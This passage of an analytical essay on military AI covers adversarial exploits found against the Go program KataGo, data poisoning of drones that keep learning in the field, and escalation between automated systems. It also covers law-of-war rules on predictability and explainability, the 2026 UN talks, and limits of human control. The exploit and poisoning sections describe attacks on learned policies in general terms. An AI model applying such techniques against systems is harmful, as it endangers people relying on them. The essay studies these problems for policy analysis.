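| Practice from weak positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice from weak positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, adversary from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, same separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
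| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did help. More search cut the separately trained adversary's win rate from 81% to 4%, and *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, reports that the 65% in the first row fell to 27% when KataGo searched 65,536 positions. Defending against any one known attack also took few resources. But most of the successful new attacks were variations on the old one. People see little difference between these variations and can defend against them about equally well, whereas what KataGo learned about one did not carry over smoothly to the next.

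According to the KataGo training site, the project released its first transformer networks in July 2026 and began moving its self-play to them in August. The new networks are stronger and more efficient than the earlier ones, but the site lists no win rates against adversaries. The ratings come from games between KataGo's own networks, so they could easily fail to reveal a weakness that all the networks share. Tseng and colleagues had already found that using a transformer did not remove the weakness, so the new design alone is not a good reason to think it is gone.

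### Would an enemy find such weaknesses in a weapon?

If a civilian delivery drone fails in 1 of every 100 situations, and nobody is trying to cause those situations, it will fail about 1% of the time. An enemy who discovers one of these situations can try to create it every time. Some civil systems, such as fraud detectors, also have opponents, but most do not face a well-funded organisation trying to defeat them.

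Freezing a policy makes it easier to test but also easier to exploit. A trick that works once will keep working in the same conditions, on every drone running that policy, until the owners change the software.

To repeat the KataGo method, an enemy would need a copy of the policy to practise against. It could plausibly get one, since the computer that investigators examined after the Zaporizhzhia attack was unencrypted. An enemy that recovered a working network from a wreck could run it as often as it liked.

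In other ways, a weapon would be harder to attack than a Go program. An attacker in Go can put a stone exactly where it is needed and rehearse over a huge number of games. A trick against a drone has to work despite smoke, sensor noise and imperfect timing. To rehearse it, the enemy would have to either build a good simulator or practise in battle, where failed attempts get people killed. But Tseng and colleagues argue that it should be unusually easy to build a robust system for Go, because the rules give an attacker few options and the programs are so strong. They expect open-ended uses to be harder to defend.

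These arguments are compatible, since one is about how much effort it takes to find an attack and the other is about how hard it is to rule out all attacks. We can infer almost nothing from the win rates about how often a weapon would fail. But there is no obvious reason why only board-game programs would perform excellently on average and still have weaknesses that an opponent can exploit repeatedly.

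Other games gave similar results. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) tested self-play agents in small games, mostly forms of poker, where an opponent could remove some of the agents' available actions. This is loosely like jamming a drone's radio link. Removing well-chosen actions did 2.2 times as much damage as removing random ones in a game with 50 states, and 4.8 times as much in a related game with 5,531 states. Further training did not restore the agents' performance. These are tiny games, so the trend may not continue in larger ones.

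Enemies exploited weaknesses in weapons long before machine learning. For example, pilots drop flares to draw off heat-seeking missiles. But engineers understand why a flare works, which helps them design a missile that ignores it. If a weapon uses a neural network, an enemy can find a trick by trial and error without understanding why it works, and the weapon's builders may not understand why either.

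### Systems that react to one another

Two automated systems can produce a result that neither side chose. Suppose country A's system launches 1.35 drones for every drone it detects from country B, and B's system launches 0.8 for every drone it detects from A. Each full round multiplies the number of drones by

1.35 × 0.8 = 1.08

Ten drones become about 470 after 50 rounds. If each round takes two seconds, this takes under two minutes, unless a side runs out of drones or somebody steps in. B's builders could have tested their system for years and found that it always responded with less than it faced. The escalation depends on the product of the two numbers, and each side probably keeps its own number secret. A learned policy would not have a fixed number, because its response would vary with the situation.

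A misunderstanding can start such a loop. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation* describes a border-patrol system that mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire or recommends doing so. A human guard could make the same mistake, but a commander would usually have more time to stop the exchange. Eckersley considers the interaction between opposing systems the greatest risk of military AI, because the systems are complex and neither side can model them together in advance.

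RAND, a US research organisation, explored this in a wargame about a future conflict in which both sides had many autonomous systems. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong et al., 2020) reports that the speed of these systems led to inadvertent escalation. Because people in a wargame make assumptions about how the machines would behave, the result shows that such escalation is plausible but not how likely it is. Uncrewed systems could also make escalation less likely, since leaders may feel less pressure to retaliate for a lost drone than for a dead pilot.

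### Policies that keep learning in the field

If a policy keeps learning after deployment, the enemy can influence what it learns. For example, a drone might patrol one of two roads each night, choosing the one with the higher estimated number of enemy trucks. The estimates start at 8 for the northern road and 5 for the southern. After each patrol, the drone moves the estimate for the road it visited a tenth of the way towards the number of trucks it found. If the enemy stays off the northern road, the estimate for that road falls to 7.2 after one night, 6.5 after two and 4.7 after five. The drone then switches to the southern road, and the enemy can use the northern one.

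The drone will not detect its mistake unless it sometimes takes the road it has rated worse. Its software is working as its builders intended, and each update is reasonable given what the drone observed. Eckersley uses the term "data poisoning" for the more general tactic of feeding a system examples that make it learn the wrong thing.

Continued learning can also correct mistakes. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent that kept learning in levels where the coin had moved began to pursue the coin, even though it received no rewards there. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a Go program might resist adversaries better if it could update itself while they were still looking for a weakness. An armed force would have to either let the drone change faster than its testers could check it or accept that the enemy may adapt first.

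## Does the law of war require an explanation, or only predictable behaviour?

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war, requires attackers to judge beforehand what an attack is likely to do, which they can do only if they can predict, at least roughly, how their weapons will behave. Lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether someone must also be able to explain that behaviour. The main rules on attacks do not mention explanations, but sometimes an explanation is the best available basis for a prediction.

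### What people must know before an attack

Suppose a commander is considering a small munition that can circle over a five-kilometre square for up to thirty minutes and dive on the first tank it finds. A neural network recognises tanks, and a frozen policy trained by reinforcement learning decides where to search and when to dive.

The rules that apply to this attack are in *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions.

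| Rule | Articles | What people must know beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction: attack only combatants and military objectives | 48, 51 and 52 | Which objects could trigger a dive, and whether they would be military objectives at that moment |
| No indiscriminate attacks | 51(4) | Whether they can direct the munition at a specific military objective and limit its effects |
| Proportionality: no attack expected to cause excessive civilian harm for the military advantage anticipated | 51(5) and 57(2) | How much civilian harm to expect, and how much the attack would help |
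| Precautions: take all feasible steps to spare civilians | 57 | What is in the area, whether another weapon would do less harm, and whether anyone could still call off the attack |
| Weapon review | 36 | Whether international law would prohibit using the munition in some or all circumstances |

The encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions* reports that 175 states had ratified the treaty by June 2025. The United States, Iran and Pakistan had signed but not ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey had not signed. However, *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (Lawand, Coupland and Herby, 2006) explains that the bans on indiscriminate weapons and disproportionate attacks are also part of customary law, which binds all parties to a conflict.

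Distinction is easier for some targets than for others. An object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. A tank usually meets this test by its nature, but a civilian truck meets it only while soldiers are using it. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) therefore recommends that states restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature.

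When there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, attackers must treat that person as one. A similar presumption protects houses, schools and other normally civilian objects. The recogniser's confidence is a poor measure of doubt, as the barn mistaken for a truck showed.

The munition also allows the commander's last judgement to come as much as thirty minutes before the strike, whereas a soldier with a rifle can look at the target just before firing. In the ICRC's view, the attack begins when someone activates the weapon. On that view, the commander must be satisfied that every possible strike would be lawful, anywhere in the area and at any time in the half hour, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. The ICRC acknowledges that others define the start of an attack differently.

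Reviewers assess weapons earlier and more generally. According to the ICRC's *Article 36 of Additional Protocol I*, they need to consider a weapon's normal or expected use but not every possible misuse. Lawand and colleagues tell them to examine a technical description, the accuracy and reliability of the targeting mechanism, the area the weapon covers, and whether users can limit its effects in time and space. Reviewers can attach conditions to their approval, such as a ban on use in towns.

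Lawand and colleagues write that the duty to review new weapons arguably applies even to states outside the treaty, because no state may use an illegal weapon. The United States and Sweden had set up formal reviews by 1974, three years before the treaty. But in 2006, the ICRC knew of only a limited number of states with review procedures.

### From predictable behaviour to predictable effects

Suppose tests show that the recogniser identifies 95% of the tanks it comes across and mistakes 0.5% of civilian trucks for tanks. If the munition comes across vehicles at random and dives on the first one it takes for a tank, the chance that it hits a truck is

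0.005C / (0.95T + 0.005C)

where T is the number of tanks in the area and C is the number of civilian trucks. With 10 tanks and 20 trucks, the chance is about 1%. If nine tanks then leave and 180 more trucks arrive, carrying families away from the fighting, it rises to about 51%. The munition and its error rates have not changed.

Wood argues that a system should be judged by whether people can predict what it will do given various inputs, not by whether they know which inputs it will meet. This is a sensible test for a machine, but a commander needs to know both. Proportionality depends on expected harm, so the commander also has to forecast who will be in the area. A shorter flight over a smaller area makes that forecast easier. If families could plausibly reach the road within half an hour, the commander might have to cut the flight to ten minutes or not release the munition.

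The policy complicates matters because it chooses where to search and when to dive. If training rewarded it for hitting tanks, and stationary tanks were easier to hit, it might have learned to wait until a tank stops. If tanks spend a tenth of their time in villages but make half of their stops there, about half of the strikes would then be in villages. A commander who expected one strike in ten in villages would badly underestimate the danger to civilians.

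Testers could discover this without an explanation of the policy by plotting where the munition dived in several hundred realistic trials. But the trials would have to include villages, and someone would have to think of making the plot. As with the recogniser that relied on dust plumes, engineers who found the tendency by examining the network could foresee the problem before the first trial. An explanation is therefore one way to get the prediction that the law requires.

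### The case for requiring explanations

The ICRC holds that using an autonomous weapon whose output people cannot understand, predict or explain amounts to "blind firing". Its main reason is that the user could not direct the weapon at a specific military objective or limit its effects. This is a good argument for requiring predictability, but it supports requiring explanations only if people cannot make adequate predictions without them.

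The difference matters for a black-box weapon with an excellent record in the conditions where a commander wants to use it. The ICRC's reason for proposing a treaty ban might not apply to such a weapon, but the ban itself still could, because it covers weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict *and* explain.

Precision-guided bombs provide a better case for requiring some understanding of how a weapon works. A crew needs to know whether a bomb uses satellite or laser guidance, because an enemy can disrupt satellite guidance with false signals and laser guidance with smoke. The crew does not have to explain every small turn the bomb makes. Similarly, the ICRC argues that users of an autonomous weapon must understand how its sensors and algorithms work and whether darkness, weather or enemy deception could affect them. But even the builders of a neural network may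 be unable to list what would defeat it, as the weaknesses of the Go program KataGo showed.

According to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), two provisions of a UN draft on autonomous weapons together put the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks into practice. One bans the use of weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit, and the other requires predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. But the ICRC acknowledges in its longer paper that states disagree about which limits follow from existing law, so explainability cannot be called a settled legal duty.

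The proportionality rule gives a stronger reason for short flights and a working off switch than for explanations, although some people think it requires explanations because it depends so much on context. For example, destroying a radar may bring a large advantage if it opens the way for an attack on the enemy's whole air-defence system, but very little if that attack has been cancelled. A munition that recognises radars does not have this information, so even a perfect explanation of its dive would not supply it. The commander has to weigh the advantage before release and, if possible, stop the munition when the situation changes.

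Explanations are more clearly useful after a failure. Suppose a munition of this type hits a bus on its fortieth mission. Before the next mission, the commander needs to know whether this was a rare error or was caused by a condition that still holds, such as low sun. If nobody can tell, the commander can no longer safely use the error rate from earlier tests to estimate civilian harm. Because every copy runs the same policy, the commander may have to ground all of them.

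Accountability is another reason to want explanations. Article 36, an organisation named after the weapon-review provision, argues in *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability* that opacity makes it harder both to predict outcomes and to hold people responsible for them. Civil authorities have responded to automated decisions by requiring intelligible systems and explanations for people whom such decisions harm. The organisation argues that a similar legal requirement for weapons would rule out systems that function in certain ways and give reviewers and courts a basis for their judgements. This is mainly an argument for a new rule, and it does not specify how detailed an explanation would have to be.

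### Are dogs, shells, medicines and soldiers fair comparisons?

Wood questions how much explanations would help during an attack. If nobody is supervising the munition, nobody can read its explanation before it dives. A list made beforehand of everything that might affect its choices would be either too long to use or incomplete.

Explanations can also mislead. Wood cites an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin in which a program highlighted almost the same parts of a dog picture as evidence for "Siberian husky" and for "transverse flute". Someone who saw only the husky explanation might have thought the program was working well.

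Even an intelligible system can contribute to a disaster. In 1988, the crew of the US cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter jet and shot it down, killing 290 civilians. Wood attributes this to failures in how the crew, their equipment and other units worked together, not to any inherent opacity in the ship's combat system. These examples show that explanations can be useless or insufficient, but they do not show that testing is enough. Much of the argument for that claim rests on comparisons with other things that people use without fully understanding them.

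Wood, who can tell apart six kinds of sniffing by a pet dog, argues that a combat dog's handler would predict its behaviour better than an animal psychologist would. The handler's knowledge comes from long familiarity with one animal, which nobody can gain with a munition that explodes on its first successful mission. But all copies of a frozen policy are the same, so records of a thousand flights help predict the next munition's behaviour much more than records of a thousand dogs help predict the next dog's. The copies also share their faults. Dogs are a weak guide to what the law permits because, as Wood notes, there is a gap in the law on animal combatants.

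An artillery crew often cannot explain why a particular shell landed 40 metres to the left, but it knows roughly how shells scatter, and that the scatter changes gradually with range and wind. A recogniser's error rate, by contrast, may jump when one detail of the scene changes. Artillery crews also rely on probabilities, which weakens the ICRC's doubt that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects of a complex swarm whose behaviour people can predict only through probability distributions. The important question is whether good evidence supports the probabilities in the conditions of use.

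The philosopher Alex London defended opaque but accurate medical systems in 2019, pointing out that doctors often use treatments without knowing how they work. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone discovered its mechanism. Trials can justify using such treatments because future patients will probably resemble the people in the trial. A future battle may not resemble a weapon's tests, particularly if the enemy is trying to make sure it doesn't. Patients can also usually refuse a drug, whereas civilians near a tank have no say in whether the weapon is used.

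Nobody can inspect a soldier's brain to find out why they fired, and a soldier's sincere account of a split-second decision may be wrong. It would be unfair to demand a complete and accurate causal explanation from software when no person can give one. But soldiers' reasons are still useful, because a commander can ask a soldier beforehand what they would do if a bus stopped beside the tank, and correct a bad answer. A soldier who understands why the bus matters can apply the same reason to an ambulance or a tractor, whereas engineers would have to test the munition with each vehicle.

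The comparison with soldiers also helps show that it is the commander's reasons that matter in law. Article 57 places duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". A commander might say that the munition had worked well in similar terrain and weather, that surveillance showed an empty road, and that no convoy could arrive within thirty minutes. These are reasons to expect a lawful attack, even if nobody can explain the dive. A commander who knows only that the munition worked well in a different country lacks such reasons.

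Tested reliability can be enough, but only if the tests covered the relevant conditions and the commander has good reason to expect those conditions to last. Human reasons are a fair standard for the decision to release the munition, but a less useful one for the network's calculation.

### Weapons that keep learning after their review

Hua (2020), in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, discusses future weapons that would learn from experience as they operated. Hua accepts that they would be hard to predict and understand, but disputes that this would make them unlawful. The weapons might analyse far more data than a person could, so requiring a person to approve every attack could lead to more civilian deaths.

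Hua endorses a test proposed by the lawyer Alan Schuller, under which no further human control is necessary during the attack if it is reasonably predictable that the weapon will comply with IHL. This test usefully separates predicting compliance from predicting individual actions. People may not know which route a munition will take, but if it cannot leave an area of open sea with no civilian ships, they can predict that it will not hit one.

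Hua argues that reasonable predictability may not be enough. If designers could program a weapon to minimise civilian harm, the principle of military necessity would require them to make its compliance as predictable as possible. However, a munition rewarded only for avoiding civilian harm would learn never to attack. Its designers would need a reward that balanced two aims, such as

military value − 20 × expected civilian deaths

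If a tank is worth 1 and the expected number of civilian deaths is 0.02, the result is 0.6, and the munition attacks. If a ceasefire is about to begin and the tank is really worth only 0.3, the result is −0.1, and the munition should not attack. But it may have no information about the ceasefire. The designers have also decided in advance that one civilian death outweighs up to twenty tanks in every battle where the munition is used. Hua's proposal therefore still requires a proportionality judgement, but leaves much of it to people who know less about the particular attack.

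Learning can also make a completed review out of date. According to the ICRC, states must review a weapon again if learning affects how it selects or engages targets. Repeating the review is manageable if engineers retrain the policy at home and submit each new version, but 200 reusable munitions that learned separately could need 200 reviews.

GIGA, a research institute in Hamburg, goes further and calls reviews before deployment "meaningless" for systems that evolve unpredictably in use. That is too sweeping, because reviewers can make their approval conditional. They could require the recogniser to stay frozen and allow only the flight controls to adapt to wind. Even this might change the munition's effects, for example by letting it reach a village that bad weather had previously put out of range. Someone would still have to decide how much change should trigger another review. GCSP's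 *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* looks for guidance in reviews of cyber weapons, which also evolve.

No one can carry out a new review during a thirty-minute flight. If the munition learned in the air, the policy the commander approved might have changed by the time of the dive. The ICRC concludes that weapons whose functioning can change in this way after an attack begins would probably be indiscriminate by nature.

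### Who is responsible for harm nobody foresaw?

Suppose the munition hits a bus and kills the people on it because low sunlight caused the recogniser to misidentify the bus. Legal responsibility for the deaths depends largely on what people knew or should have found out.

A commander who knew about the problem and released the munition at sunset anyway probably violated the rules on precautions, and perhaps the ban on indiscriminate attacks. Under Article 85, launching an indiscriminate attack knowing that it will cause excessive civilian harm can be a war crime. If testers knew about the problem but their warning never reached the commander, the fault may lie mainly with them or with the system for passing on warnings.

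Perhaps nobody knew because nobody had tested the munition in low sunlight. Low sunlight is foreseeable, so the reviewers would have difficulty defending their approval. A commander also cannot escape responsibility simply by saying that the weapon was unpredictable, because releasing a weapon without a sound basis for predicting its effects is itself a mistake.

The hardest case is a rare failure that careful people could not have anticipated. The attack may have been lawful, because the rules depend on the harm attackers could expect, not only the harm that occurred. Article 91 makes a state responsible for all acts of its armed forces but provides for compensation only when the state has violated the rules, so the victims' families might have no claim under it. This can happen with any weapon, but black boxes could make it more common by producing failures that are harder to anticipate.

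To tell these cases apart, investigators need the attack log, the test results and a record of which results the commander had seen. They also need to establish that sunlight caused the error, because otherwise they will not know which missing test or warning mattered. If the policy was frozen, they can replay the dive in different lighting and see whether the munition still targets the bus. If the munition was learning in flight, the explosion probably destroyed the version of the policy that made the mistake, unless the munition had been sending its weights back to base.

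## Have states agreed to require predictable or explainable weapons?

States have not agreed to require this. In 2026, states discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations considered a clause calling for weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. They dropped all four words from the report they adopted that September and replaced them with a looser requirement that people can understand the use and expected effects of such weapons. Some of these states have promised more in their own policies, but they can change those policies at any time.

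The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons, such as mines and incendiary weapons. The talks involve 128 countries, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The treaty's Group of Governmental Experts works by consensus, so a few determined delegations can remove a sentence that most others support.

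### How the four words came and went

The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 barred the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. It also called for testing and training so that people would understand a weapon's capabilities and limitations, and for understandable controls and displays. These provisions covered much of what predictability means, but the draft did not use any of the four words or require anyone to explain a weapon's outputs.

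In March 2026, Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, called for the four concepts to return (*Box IV*, 2026). They were back in the draft report that went out on 7 July (date from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, 2026). In August, the Group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, suggested a stricter version. It dropped the word "adequate", which some delegations found ambiguous, and applied predictability to a weapon's effects as well as its operation.

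| Date | Text | Qualities named |
|---|---|---|
| 18 December 2025 | Rolling text | None of the four |
| 7 July 2026 | Draft report | Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability |
| 3 September 2026 | Revised draft | Predictability, reliability and traceability |
| Night of 4–5 September 2026 | Adopted report | None of the four |

On 2 and 3 September, delegates argued about the clause. Their statements appear in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a set of transcripts made by speech-recognition software. These are not official records, and they contain obvious errors, such as "loss" for "LAWS", so quotations from them may not be exact.

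### Does each word have its own job?

Pakistan's delegate gave the fullest defence of the clause, according to the United Nations transcript. Pakistan argued that before an attack, a person has to judge whether the weapon's effects will be lawful. They can do this only if the weapon is predictable, and their judgement means little unless the weapon is also reliable. After an attack, states have to investigate possible violations and hold individuals accountable, which Pakistan said they cannot do without traceability and explainability. Brazil also separated predictability and reliability from traceability and explainability, and said that the first two follow directly from the existing duty to anticipate and limit a weapon's effects.

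Italy said explainability is also useful before any attack, because people who understand how a system reaches its outputs are better able to find and correct its biases.

The United Kingdom wanted to drop "traceable" and refer only to explainability. According to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon, its delegate said that "traceable" in AI policy generally means that people can reconstruct how an output came about, not that they can trace a weapon back to a responsible person. The UK considered this close to explaining the output.

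This is a fair account of how specialists use the word, but the proposal would have made traceability, a modest requirement, depend on explainability, a difficult one. Engineers can keep a good log even if nobody can explain the outputs it records. If the text asked only for explainability, a state could argue that the requirement was unrealistic and keep poor records too. In his revised draft of 3 September, the chair kept "traceable" and removed "explainable".

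### Undefined words and impossible standards

Russia objected that the concepts were unclear and that nobody had shown how to apply them in practice. Its delegate offered to help define them but would not accept a text that merely mentioned them. India was willing to work with "predictable" and "reliable" but had reservations about "explainable" and "traceable", because they are not terms of the law of war and weapon designers would not know what the terms required. China asked the chair to delete every term except "reliable", so that international rules would not intrude too far into countries' domestic affairs.

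According to the United Nations transcript of 3 September, a speaker from Nottingham University answered the complaint about definitions by offering some. The speaker defined predictability, for example, as "reliably anticipating outputs, behavior, and performance" under foreseeable conditions of use. Norway had already argued that the Group was drafting elements for others to develop, not the final instrument, and that it is never possible to settle every interpretation of a concept.

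Norway's reply is convincing for a text at this stage. A court would struggle to apply an undefined word in a treaty, but negotiators can later define a word in a list of elements if it is still there. Russia also did little in public to follow up its offer to work on definitions. When the Group reached the clause on 3 September, Russia proposed new wording only for the part on testing.

Even with agreed definitions, states would still have to decide how predictable a weapon must be. Turkey warned that absolute predictability "is not a realistic technical standard for learning systems", and that the clause, read literally, might demand a guarantee nobody could give for any complex system. France said that total explainability may be neither possible nor necessary for weapons that use machine learning. Both wanted to put "adequately" or a similar word before the disputed terms, and Australia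 and Singapore agreed. Pakistan said it was not asking for absolute predictability.

"Adequately" has its own weakness, since each state could decide what was adequate. Australia's version dealt with this best, because it tied adequacy to a purpose. In the United Nations transcript, its delegate says that a system should be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement and to ensure that its functioning and effects comply with the law. On that reading, the standard would depend on the setting, so the same tank-hunting munition could be adequately predictable over an empty desert but not over a road full of refugees.

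### Does existing law already demand this?

The US delegate objected that "there should not be an abstract requirement to understand the weapon system", arguing that the law of war contains no such rule. The US proposed tying the paragraph to the rules on attacks. Under its wording, people should be able to understand a weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects, and to use it in compliance with those rules. Testing would assess how reliably the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. The proposal kept understanding and reliability but did not mention traceability or explainability.

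The US and Israel also challenged the older ban on weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit. The US could accept the ideas of anticipating and limiting effects but did not want a new prohibition where existing ones already applied. Israel wanted to delete "anticipated", arguing that Article 51 of Additional Protocol I mentions only limiting a weapon's effects, and that attackers need only make reasonable efforts to assess expected harm from the information available. Its delegate said that unexpected things often happen in battle, so a separate requirement to anticipate effects would be impossible to meet.

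An attack can be lawful even if it turns out worse than expected, as Israel said, but the bar concerned weapons whose effects cannot be anticipated. A commander using such a weapon could not make the assessment that Israel accepts as a duty. The next day, Switzerland asked how a state could assess collateral damage without predicting a weapon's effects. Another delegation, which wanted to keep "anticipated" in a neighbouring paragraph, described the legal standard as "prospective and not of perfect prediction", according to a United Nations transcript.

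Delegations also disagreed about whether the Group should do more than restate the law. Ireland called the law of war "a floor, not a ceiling". It pointed to the CCW's protocol on mines and booby traps, which contains technical design specifications that the general law does not. The ICRC noted that one article of that protocol restates general rules and the next four add restrictions specific to those weapons. These provisions are good precedents for going beyond the general law. The clause also said only that states "should" take these steps, so it would not have made good practice a legal duty.

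Ukraine made the most practical argument. In the United Nations transcript, its delegate says that any responsible user or commander must want a weapon to be reliable and predictable, so the clause reflected "ordinary common sense". This suggests that the rule would place little burden on careful armed forces. But a force may want to predict whether its drones will reach a city and care much less about whom they kill there, so self-interest alone will not produce the predictability that protects civilians.

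By 3 September, a compromise looked possible. The US wanted the paragraphs on understanding and bias to state that their purpose was compliance with the law of war, and Pakistan, Ireland and Switzerland were open to this. But the US still preferred to delete the clause with the disputed words, and Israel supported that. Austria, Belgium, Panama and Peru were among those that wanted to keep it, as the United Nations transcript shows. The chair postponed the issue, and the remaining bargaining took place largely in informal meetings.

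### When does a software update need a new legal review?

States also argued about systems that change. The draft called for states to repeat a weapon's legal review after any modification with a "substantial impact" on how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. Pakistan said this mattered more for autonomous systems than for any earlier weapon.

According to the United Nations transcript, New Zealand pointed out a circularity, since a state might have to carry out a review to find out whether the impact was substantial. It suggested reviewing any change that "may affect" these functions instead. The circularity is a serious problem for neural networks. If engineers retrain a recogniser on a few thousand new pictures, most of its weights may shift slightly, and nobody can tell from the size of those shifts whether it now mistakes more buses for tanks.

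The US instead proposed that states review a modification if it could make every use of the weapon unlawful or substantially change the circumstances in which its use would be lawful. This is an improvement because it focuses on the effects of a change, and a tiny edit can have large effects while a large rewrite may have none. But engineers would still have to test the new version before anyone could tell whether the change required review.

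The chair later replaced "substantial" and similar words with "material" throughout the draft, according to the United Nations transcript of 3 September. The UK had said that weapons reviewers are more familiar with that term, but the change does not remove the circularity.

### What the adopted report kept

The Group ran out of time on Friday 4 September, so the chair "stopped the clock", a diplomatic device for unofficially extending a meeting past its deadline. Delegates adopted the report early on Saturday. Human Rights Watch reports that the final version removed all four terms, along with references to ethics and to the design and development of weapons. The organisation names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening the text. The report still affirms that human judgement and control are necessary for complying with the law, and it restricts systems that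 cannot comply.

According to the United Nations transcript, the chair's summary to a later meeting includes a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances. The word "can" was a late change. The chair had explained on 3 September that states can make it possible for people to understand a weapon but cannot guarantee that they will. A state could therefore meet this requirement by providing a good manual and sound test results, even if it did not explain how the network works and an officer never read the manual.

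It is less clear what happened to the bar on effects that people cannot anticipate and limit, because neither the chair's summary nor Human Rights Watch lists it separately. Legal reviews were in paragraph 38 of the 3 September draft, but Turkey referred to them as paragraph 37 the next day, according to a United Nations transcript, so the Group had deleted or merged an earlier paragraph overnight. That paragraph may have been the bar, which the US had called unclear and duplicative, but other paragraphs were also in dispute.

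Existing law still prohibits indiscriminate attacks, whatever happened to the bar. Turkey stated for the record that the report does not create, alter or expand any state's legal obligations. By the same reasoning, deleting a sentence from the report cannot release a state from an obligation it already had. Supporters of the bar may still have lost an explicit statement of how that law applies to autonomous weapons.

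The report went to the CCW's Review Conference. By then, according to Human Rights Watch, 76 states supported negotiating binding rules, including 70 parties to the treaty. Those 70 are about 55% of the treaty's 128 parties, a majority but far from consensus. Austria had argued that another round of discussion without a mandate to negotiate would settle nothing. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control.

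On 21 November 2026, the conference decided to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028 but did not decide whether it would be legally binding. The result could be a treaty or a political declaration, and states could restore the four words in either. The ICRC's *working paper on critical elements for inclusion in a legally binding instrument* (2026) also recommends banning autonomous weapons that are designed or used to target people directly. States could adopt that ban without agreeing on what an explanation is, but they would still need to know whether a weapon could mistake a person for a permitted target.

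### Promises states have made for themselves

Several states that resisted or questioned these words in Geneva had already accepted similar ones elsewhere. In February 2020, the US Defense Department adopted principles that its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Traceable" covers part of what others call explainability. It means that relevant staff should have an appropriate understanding of the technology and how it was developed, and that auditors should be able to examine its data sources, design and documentation.

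NATO, whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom and Turkey, adopted six principles for the use of AI in October 2021. One of them, "explainability and traceability", calls for AI applications to be appropriately understandable and transparent. Another, on reliability, calls for testing within well-defined uses throughout a system's life.

These states may have been consistent. NATO's principles guide its members' programmes, and each member has wide freedom to interpret "appropriately", whereas words in a UN text might later become a treaty rule that a rival could accuse them of breaking. But their earlier commitments make it harder to argue that the terms are too obscure to use. The UK delegate acknowledged in Geneva that they are "widely used technical terms", even though they have no distinct legal meaning.

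The January 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 is much more specific. Weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Testers must show that an autonomous weapon functions as anticipated in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. The weapon must be tested again if machine learning changes how it operates. It must complete its attacks within the time and area that its commander intended, or else stop or request further input from an operator. Senior officials must approve some types of autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding.

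Most of these rules are meant to ensure predictable behaviour, which the Department tries to achieve more through tests and operating limits than through explanations. The rules bind the Department's staff, but the Department can change them without any other country's agreement. The US government ordered a revision of the directive in June 2026.

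## Can people control a system whose reasons they cannot see?

People can control a system whose reasons they cannot see if they have enough time and can check its output without knowing those reasons. For example, a safety pilot can take over when a flight policy takes the aircraft below a safe height, even without knowing why it dived. But an operator who has only a recommendation and a few seconds to respond can do little more than accept or reject it on instinct. In experiments, people have both accepted wrong advice and rejected good advice, and explanations do not reliably prevent either mistake.

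### Four steps in three seconds

Suppose an armed drone is flying towards a vehicle that its neural network has labelled "armoured", and an operator has to approve any attack. To exercise control, the operator must notice that something may be wrong, understand the situation, decide what to do and act in time.

Opacity makes it harder for an operator to notice an error, understand it, decide what to do and act in time. A wrong label looks the same on the screen as a right one. Odd behaviour is not a reliable warning either, because a policy trained by reinforcement learning may make strange moves that work, as AlphaGo did. An operator who does notice an error may not know whether the network misread one shadow or will misread every vehicle in this light, and therefore whether to refuse one attack or end the mission. To act in time, the operator also has to anticipate the drone's next move.

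Suppose the operator needs eight seconds to study the picture and compare it with a map of friendly and civilian vehicles. If the request arrives three seconds before the last moment to attack, the operator cannot finish the check. Any approval must then be based on something else, such as the drone's past record. That approval is a formality, even though the log will record that a person authorised the attack.

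At 40 metres per second, the drone flies 120 metres in three seconds. To allow eight seconds for the check and two for the response, the request would have to arrive when the drone is still 400 metres from the vehicle, where the vehicle fills less of the picture and the network may be less accurate. An operator who runs out of time prevents the attack if the drone needs approval, but allows it if the drone attacks unless someone vetoes.

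A high volume of recommendations can leave people as little time for each check as a short window does. One person who needs eight seconds per check can handle at most 450 recommendations an hour. If 900 arrive, either half go unchecked or each gets four seconds. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) contrasts a human process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used targeting software called Maven Smart System to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. A smaller team can spend just as long on the final check, but fewer people will know the evidence behind each recommendation.

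### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

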